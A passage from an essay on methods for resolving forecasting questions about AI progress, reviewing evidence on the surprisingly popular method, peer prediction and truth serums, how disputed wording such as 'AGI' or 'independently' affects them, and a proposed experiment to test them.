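| The same elections, self-described experts | 77% | 72% | 86% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly fans | 66% | 67% | 68% |

The method did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown they knew the subject, but the gains were small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain in percentage terms was three and a half elections out of 110, with ties counting as half. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts did better than the method in every comparison.

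An earlier football study had seemed more encouraging until its researchers found a coding error. The *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi) lowered the method's score from 174 correct games out of 256 to 170, slightly below the score for a simple majority vote of the same people. In one game, the method chose the Cleveland Browns because 22% of participants picked them, when people had expected 20% to do so. The other 78% picked against the Browns, who lost.

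Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original results but found no significant improvement over majority or confidence-weighted voting in their own study. Palley and Soll's related method uses people's predictions of each other to avoid counting shared information repeatedly. It improved slightly on a plain average in coin experiments that matched its assumptions, and reduced the error by only about 1% with college basketball games.

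### Why the evidence for these mechanisms is so thin

Lehmann found the evidence for the whole field similarly sparse and weak. Researchers had tested only a few of the more than 25 mechanisms he reviewed, mainly because the mechanisms are complex. If participants can't see how their reports affect their pay, an experiment can't show whether the payments make them more honest.

Many of the experiments had other flaws. Lehmann notes six times that participants did barely better than random guessers, so they had little knowledge for any payment rule to bring out. Most studies paid a bonus only to the top scorers, which turns the mechanism into a contest and changes the incentives. In a study of energy forecasts, the truth serum gave high scores for predicting that a price would rise by 11% to 25% or by more than 50%, but negative scores for predicting anything in between, so the scores could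 hardly have reflected accuracy.

J. Wang and colleagues ranked forecasters in past tournaments by five kinds of peer score and combined the forecasts of only the top tenth. All five scores slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets. Like other tests on existing forecasts, this one did not measure incentives, but it suggests that agreement can reveal skill when people are honest and well informed.

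Lehmann wants simpler mechanisms and argues that they should compete with asking people directly what they believe, which often works well. Simplicity would make the incentives clearer, but participants would also see more clearly that they are paid for agreeing. Players in the Halloween experiment understood their payment table well enough to settle on a single claim. A simpler formula also wouldn't help a platform distinguish ten independent signs from ten copies of the same one.

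### Hidden facts and disputed words

The running question combines a hidden fact with a dispute about words. An auditor could find out from a laboratory's records how many hours of research AI systems do there, but even the complete records wouldn't settle whether "most of the research work" refers to hours or ideas.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises both kinds of question. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers and confirmed every step, so nobody has to vote on whether the proof is correct. But Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires the AI to have worked independently. People could know exactly what Alpöge and Claude each contributed and still disagree about whether Claude worked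 independently. LEAP's wording, "solve or substantially assist", makes such a dispute less likely.

When informed people agree on the facts but not on the word, each method collects something different:

| Method | What people have reason to report or predict |
|---|---|
| Named source | Whether the source's figure or announcement will satisfy the rule |
| Peer prediction | The answer that best predicts how colleagues use the word |
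| Reciprocal scoring | The other group's typical view |
| Self-resolving market | The view that will prevail among later forecasters |
| Vote | The reading that most voters will adopt |
| Appointed judge | The judge's definition |

The surprisingly popular method has the same problem. Suppose 40% of AI researchers say that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and researchers had predicted that only 30% would. The method selects "yes", but the result shows only that this view is more common than researchers expected. The people who knew about Harrisburg had a fact that the majority lacked, but the 40% may know nothing that their colleagues don't.

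Paying people to answer honestly doesn't give a question a true answer either. Lehmann describes an experiment in which a researcher told participants that the truth serum would reward honest answers to philosophical questions. Their answers changed on four of the seven questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. Lehmann doubts that such questions have a shared truth that people could have evidence about, and without one, nobody can say whether the changed answers were better.

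A platform can still ask openly about opinion. LEAP defines AGI in detail and asks for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert forecast is 80%. The question is clear, and it is useful as long as readers treat it as a question about what the panelists will say.

It is easy to confuse a forecast of what a panel will say with a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected after it misreported a question about what panelists would say. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to choose a description of the future isn't giving that future a 30% chance. She may be certain that it won't happen and also certain that 30% of the panel will think it has.

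### A test with the answers held back

To find out when agreement matches the truth, researchers need questions whose answers can be checked but don't affect anyone's pay. The experiments with urns and marbles used such questions on a small scale. For AI, a laboratory could supply unpublished results that only the experimenter knows, or researchers could use questions that resolve within a year. They could truthfully tell participants that the outcome wouldn't change their reward.

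The researchers would randomly assign people to a flat fee, ordinary scoring or one of the mechanisms. Lehmann suggests offering each person a fair bet on the true answer afterwards. Someone who reported 30% but bets as if the chance were 50% probably did not report honestly. He also suggests giving groups a chance to collude, to see how easily they find a more profitable agreement.

The experiment should also vary how much of the participants' evidence overlaps. Some groups would receive ten separate clues and others ten copies of a single clue, without being told which. No payment rule can distinguish these groups if the participants can't, but the results would show how often real forecasters notice the copying and adjust for it.

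Such a test would have to be large. Prelec and colleagues simulated studies of their own method with 50 questions and 30 people, under ideal assumptions, and only 40% of the simulated studies found a statistically significant advantage over majority voting. A test on AI would need more than 50 questions, because the answers to so many AI questions depend on the same pace of progress.

If a mechanism beat the flat fee on several hundred varied questions, including many that most forecasters got wrong, a platform would have good reason to use it for facts that stay hidden. An experimenter couldn't run the same test on whether a system is AGI, because there would be no known answer to withhold.
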